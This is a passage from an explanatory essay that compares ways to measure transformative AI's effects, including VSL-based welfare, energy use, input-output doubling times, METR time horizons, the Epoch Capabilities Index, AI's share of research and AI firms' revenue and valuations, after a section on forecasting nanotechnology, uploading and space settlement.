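The forecast is at least possible for nanotechnology, because experiments could be quick and the first machines could be tiny. For spacecraft, whether it is possible depends on whether "develop" means design or launch. Accelerating one tonne to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly as much energy as the world uses in a year. Reaching half the speed of light takes about eight days' worth of world energy use. AI might design a ship in a year, but launching anything heavy at such speeds would first require a far larger energy industry. A probe weighing a few grams would avoid most of this problem.

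Amodei is more cautious about uploading. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it beyond the first five to ten years of powerful AI, the period of his "compressed 21st century" in biology. His view is compatible with Cotra's because they discuss different technologies, but a single growth rate would give no reason to expect one technology so much later than another.

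The National Research Council also calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, manufacturers would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. But it added that silicon transistors would stop working before then and that companies might no longer have a reason to keep shrinking chip features. Making atomic-scale patterns on a chip would also be far short of building a machine that could make almost anything.

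Predicted dates for space travel have a poor record. In 2017, Musk aimed to send people to Mars in 2024. His short-term forecasts have recently been more accurate. Foust reports that in early August 2026 Musk expected to try catching Starship at the end of that month, and SpaceX did so in mid-November. He now aims for rapid reuse of both stages in 2027. That would be an important step towards cheap transport, but it would be little help in predicting when a million people could live on Mars without help.

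### The same speed-up applied to all three

To see how much the differences matter, suppose that each technology would take 70 years at today's pace, that research, construction and waiting happen one after another, and that AI makes research ten times as fast. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Research | Construction | Waiting | Total with research 10 times as fast | Total with construction also 10 times as fast |
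|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | 20 years | 35 years | 15 years | 52 years | 20.5 years |
| Mind uploading | 50 years | 10 years | 10 years | 25 years | 16 years |
| Nanotechnology | 60 years | 7 years | 3 years | 16 years | 9.7 years |

If work started in 2027, all three technologies would arrive in 2097 without AI. With AI, nanotechnology would arrive in 2043, mind uploading in 2052 and space settlement in 2079. These dates span 36 years even though AI speeds up research equally for all three.

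Faster construction brings settlement forward by another 31 years, but uploading by only nine and nanotechnology by about six. If output were growing by 30% a year, and the growth consisted of power plants, factories and rockets, there would therefore be good reason to expect space settlement sooner. The same growth rate in entertainment or medical care would be much weaker evidence.

The assumption that each takes 70 years hides the largest uncertainty, which is how much research each one needs and whether it can work at all. If nanotechnology needed 600 years of research at today's pace instead of 60, it would take 70 years even with the speed-up and arrive after the other two. If Drexler's machines can't work, it would never arrive.

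The technologies could also change each other's requirements. Nanotechnology might provide cheap brain scanners, or machines that could build a Martian town from local rock. Uploaded people would need no air or crops, so settling Mars could require much less work on life support. They could travel there by radio once someone had built a computer to receive them, and no one would have to wait for a child to grow up in Martian gravity.

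## Measures that answer what GDP cannot

Engineers can follow progress towards a Mars settlement or a brain emulation without GDP, because each has its own indicator. Trammell suggests doing the same for broader questions. He would track energy use to see how quickly civilisation is using up the resources of the universe, and what people pay to reduce their risk of death to see how well off they are. The alternatives to GDP also have serious faults, and much of the evidence about AI itself comes from the companies that sell it.

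### Welfare across countries

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) built a welfare index from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. The index for France is the percentage of American consumption that would make living as a randomly chosen American as attractive as living as a randomly chosen French person.

Average consumption in France is 60% of the American level, but the index puts French living standards at 92%, according to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality contribute equally to the difference, each raising the French figure by about 15%. Poorer countries fall further behind rich ones on the index than on GDP, because their people die younger and their incomes are more unequal.

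Despite these differences, the index correlates very strongly with GDP per person across countries. This is the best evidence for GDP as a guide to living standards, since adding information about health, free time and inequality changes the broad ranking of countries very little. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, as with other alternatives to GDP, because both measures include consumption. The two also differ more in their growth over time than in how they rank countries. From the 1980s to the mid-2000s, living standards as measured by the index grew by about 3% a year and incomes by about 2%. At those rates, living standards double in about 23 years and incomes in about 35.

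The index would be least reliable during the kind of change forecasters expect from AI. Jones and Klenow warn that it is "not good at capturing transition dynamics". Like life expectancy, it uses one year's data to describe a whole lifetime. It assumes that consumption grows at a common rate and that leisure and death rates at each age stay the same. Their example is China after 1978, where a newborn could expect a far better life than the 1978 figures suggested. If AI were about to cure most diseases, the index would show the improvement only as death rates fell.

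Trammell's more fundamental objection is that the index starts from real consumption, so it is path-dependent, as real GDP is. The human development index and similar measures have the same problem. In the economy with food and string quartets, adding life expectancy would not restore the correct ranking.

### Welfare from the value of a statistical life

The measure by Trammell and Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead of real consumption. The VSL is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives the example of workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Together, 10,000 such workers would need $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

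People pay more to stay alive if they expect a better life, but also if money matters less to them. Let W be lifetime utility, meaning how good people expect the rest of their lives to be compared with death, and let u′ be the extra utility from one more dollar of spending. Someone who dies loses W. Dividing by u′ converts that loss into dollars:

VSL = W / u′

Nobody can observe u′ directly, but only its growth rate matters for the growth of W:

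g(W) = g(VSL) + g(u′)

Interest rates provide the missing term. Suppose someone values next year's utility 1% less than this year's and can earn 4.7% interest. If an extra dollar next year were worth as much to them as one today, they would gain by saving more. They keep saving until next year's extra dollar is worth about 3.7% less, so u′ falls by that much a year. In general, u′ grows at the rate of time preference, ρ, minus the interest rate, i. This gives

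g(W) = g(VSL) + ρ − i

The formula works with ordinary dollar figures and needs no price index, because inflation raises both the growth of the VSL and the interest rate, and the two effects cancel out. New products, cleaner air and greater freedom all count as long as they make people more willing to pay to stay alive.

In preliminary slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States. For 1940 to 1980 they use estimates by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who compared the wages of safer and more dangerous jobs in each census. For 2024 they use the government's figure of $13.7 million.

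| Period | Growth in VSL (% a year) | Growth in value of an extra dollar (% a year) | Growth in lifetime utility (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6 | −0.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–60 | 3.2 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–70 | 11.5 | −4.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–80 | 9.6 | −6.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | −3.7 | 2.3 |

For the whole period, the calculation gives growth in lifetime utility of 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by e^(0.023 × 84), or about 6.9, over 84 years. If the VSL had instead risen in proportion to income, the gain would be 5.1-fold. According to the working paper's abstract, lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold. The conventional method, which puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, gives roughly a doubling. On this evidence, conventional figures miss much of the improvement in American lives, perhaps because new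 goods made further spending more worthwhile.

The results for individual periods are much less believable. They imply that lifetime utility nearly tripled in the 1940s, rose by only 12% in the 1950s, doubled in the 1960s and has fallen by about a fifth since 1980. It seems unlikely that lives improved so unevenly, or that they got worse for four decades while people lived longer. Errors in the VSL are a more likely explanation.

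The source of the data changes in 1980, when the decline begins. Costa and Kahn studied men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, whereas the 2024 figure applies to everyone. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier version of the argument, Trammell doubted for this reason that extending the series to the present would teach us much. The US Department of Transportation adopted its method in 2013 and has since only adjusted the value for changes in prices and real income, so the 2024 figure isn't a new measurement. A benefit of AI that left prices and real income unchanged would therefore not affect the official VSL, which defeats the purpose of using it to find what GDP misses.

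The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills, because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for safety and convenience. Over 84 years, each further point divides the result by e^0.84, or 2.3. Adding four points instead of one turns the 5.1-fold gain into a fall to about 0.4 of the 1940 level. Trammell and Jones confirm this in their working paper, where lifetime utility falls by more than half. Shares have returned several points more than bills, so such a rate isn't absurd, though much of the extra return is compensation for risk.

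Other assumptions could make the gain larger. Raising the rate of time preference from 1% to 2% would increase the gain from 6.9-fold to about 16-fold. The formula also assumes that savers can buy annuities that pay extra because some buyers die early. Without annuities, the gain in the slides is 17-fold.

Even perfect data wouldn't show why the VSL rose. People may have become more afraid of death because fewer of them believe in heaven, or they may have overestimated the danger of some jobs. Savers may also have done better than they expected for decades, so that the value of an extra dollar to them fell faster than interest rates implied. Trammell considers each of these at least a small part of the explanation, and the authors call their calculation "just suggestive", according to Faster, Please!.

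Trammell and Jones hope that the VSL will capture benefits of AI that GDP misses. In principle, it could do so early, because W covers the rest of a person's life and would rise as soon as people expected AI to improve it. But if AI improved lives by an extra 1% a year, choosing an interest rate one point too high would hide the whole effect. Until economists have yearly VSL estimates made by a consistent method, the VSL is more useful as evidence that conventional welfare figures may be badly wrong than as a way to monitor AI. GDP-B surveys are easier to repeat, but they measure only how much money users would accept to give up particular products.

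### Energy use and factories that copy themselves

Energy use shows an economy's physical size. A joule is the same in every year, so the total doesn't depend on prices or on which goods became cheap first. Utilities meter electricity for billing, so a company can't easily exaggerate its use. Saturation is also a more distant problem, since the world uses about 20 trillion watts and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that much power as sunlight. But if energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 13 years.

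The main weakness of energy use as a measure is that it doesn't show what people get from the energy. If AI chips become twice as efficient every two or three years, as Davidson estimated, a data centre with a constant supply of electricity could do 10 to 32 times as much computing after a decade, while its energy use stayed the same. Conversely, energy use would rise if a country wasted more fuel or burned more of it to make weapons.

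Forecasters who care about industrial power also estimate how long an automated economy would take to double. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

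A small example shows how to get a growth rate from the tables. Suppose each machine can build one machine or one power plant a year, and every two machines need one power plant. With 200 machines and 100 plants, the economy can build a total of 200 machines and plants a year. To keep two machines for every plant, it builds about 133 machines and 67 plants, so both grow by two thirds. If every machine needed its own power plant, an economy with 200 of each could add only 100 of each, and growth would fall to 50%. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for an economy with any number of industries.

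Binder applies this to the 402 industries in the 2017 US tables and adds robots and chips to replace all the workers. If the economy reinvested everything, physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half the output went to people, output would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at current costs would bring the fastest doubling time closer to two years than one. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output.

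Much of the difference from ordinary growth models comes from reinvestment. With Jones and Tonetti's starting figures, the robot economy described earlier grows by only 1.7% a year because it invests only 20% of its output. If it invested everything, it would grow by 28% a year and double in under three years. Binder's economy grows faster still, presumably because it doesn't need assets with low returns, such as houses.

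He argues that investors would accept so much reinvestment because robots could quickly earn back their price. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do so in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate leaves out the cost of the AI that runs the robot and assumes that the robot works as well as a person, but even a payback time ten times as long would attract a lot of investment.

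Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar conclusions in their 2025 essay for Forethought, estimating that robot factories using present-day technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that nanotechnology might eventually reduce this to weeks or days. One reader suggested that living robots could multiply at a comparable speed, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days. Nobody knows how to make such robots, so the estimate for present-day factories is more useful.

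Binder doesn't convert his result into GDP because automation would change prices so much that the conversion would mean little. He also thinks that military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds. His estimate is therefore well suited to questions about industrial capacity, but it describes a hypothetical economy in which AI can do all the necessary cognitive and physical work. It also measures the growth that owners could achieve, which may differ from the growth they would choose.

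It also applies only once the robots exist. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity growth of around 20% a year could therefore be a sign that an industrial explosion had begun, although a boom in data centres could cause some of that growth without any robots.

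Robot production is another early sign. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Humanoid production was only about 16,000 in 2025, but it had been doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit.

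These figures count the robots that people build, regardless of what the robots can do. A manufacturer could double its output with cheap machines used mostly for demonstrations at trade fairs. A better measure would be how long a group of factories takes to reproduce all its own equipment without human labour, but no group of factories can yet do this.

### What AI can do and how much research it does

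To measure AI's abilities directly, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the results. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean a company can leave the model unsupervised for that long.

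METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The exact figure is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

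The pace is also uncertain. The January estimates imply that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at just over four months, based on the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons grow 17-fold a year at the first rate and about eightfold at the second. METR's correction of a modelling assumption in March 2026 hardly matters by comparison, since it reduced recent values by up to 20%, or about one month of progress at the faster rate.

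Time horizons avoid several of GDP's problems because they can rise without anyone buying anything. But they cover tasks with clear instructions and answers that METR can check, and much real work has neither. A developer could also train a model on similar tasks, which would raise its score more than its usefulness.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader because it puts the results of many tests on one scale. For each test, Epoch AI estimates how difficult it is and how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. B ranks above A on the hard test, and A's two scores show how the tests compare in difficulty. With enough overlap between the models that took each test, Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test and add harder tests as the old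 ones become too easy.

On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores rose by 17 points in the roughly 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while US labour productivity grew by about 2% over a similar period. The index's units are arbitrary, so nobody can say how much extra output 17 points should have produced.

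Combining tests doesn't remove their faults. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Once nearly every new model can pass a test, it no longer shows which ones are better. Other tests contain errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI audited 138 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that models had seen some of the test's problems during training.

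Both measures describe what models do in tests. The research feedback in the growth models depends more on how much AI contributes to making better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The share depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May.

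Even an accurate estimate of AI's share of research work doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent time checking the results, and larger if AI also tried ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

This measure depends on its makers more than any other here. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't inspect the projects. The company might overstate the share to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. Independent tests help a little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied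 the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that AI can do most of the visible work without producing good research. Outside evaluators could learn more by comparing how long similar projects take with and without AI, and whether experts accept the results.

### What customers and investors pay

Revenue is a useful check on test scores, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. Market value, which Kokotajlo prefers to world output as an indicator, reflects what investors expect rather than what customers have bought.

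Both appear to be rising fast. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) compares the new target with a valuation of $852 billion in March, a rise of nearly two thirds. But $30 billion of shares at that price would be only about 2% of the company, so a few investors would set the price for the other 98%, which no one has offered to buy.

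Revenue figures are less speculative but can still be unclear. Companies usually quote an annualised rate, such as the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's rate at more than $40 billion. Less than seven weeks later, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Sales may have grown extraordinarily fast, but the reports may also count different things. Audited accounts would settle this. Even then, adding up AI companies' revenue would count some output twice, because some buy AI from others to make their own products.

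A company's value reflects several beliefs at once, so its price alone doesn't show whether investors are betting on transformative AI. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year. They might pay $1.4 trillion for a company that they expect to earn $140 billion a year forever, which would be a very successful business in a fairly ordinary economy. They might pay the same for a company with a 10% chance of earning $1.4 trillion a year and a 90% chance of earning nothing, which would be a bet on transformative AI.

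AI could also become transformative without making its developers valuable. If several companies sold equally good models, competition would lower prices and most of the benefit would go to users. Share prices are an especially poor warning of catastrophe, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting an event that kills them. A sudden rise in developers' share prices is still a good reason to investigate what investors have seen, and it is visible within minutes, while GDP figures take weeks to publish.

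The table lists the measures by the question each answers best.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How do living standards compare between countries? | Jones and Klenow's index | Uses one year's conditions to describe a lifetime |
| How much better have people's lives become? | VSL growth plus time preference minus the interest rate | A small error in the interest rate can reverse the result |
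| What are free AI products worth to users? | GDP-B surveys | People answer hypothetical offers |
| How much AI does a country produce? | AI satellite account | Doesn't show what the output is worth |
| How large is the economy physically? | Energy use | Ignores gains in efficiency |
| How fast could automated industry grow? | Doubling time from input-output tables | Assumes that machines can do all the work |
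| How long are the tasks AI can complete? | METR's time horizon | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| How quickly is AI improving overall? | Epoch Capabilities Index | Arbitrary units and sometimes faulty tests |
| How much AI research does AI do? | Share of projects that AI leads | Companies assess themselves |
| What do customers and investors expect from AI? | Revenue and market value | The same price can reflect very different beliefs |
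| How close is a particular technology? | Progress on its hardest remaining step | Each technology needs its own indicator |
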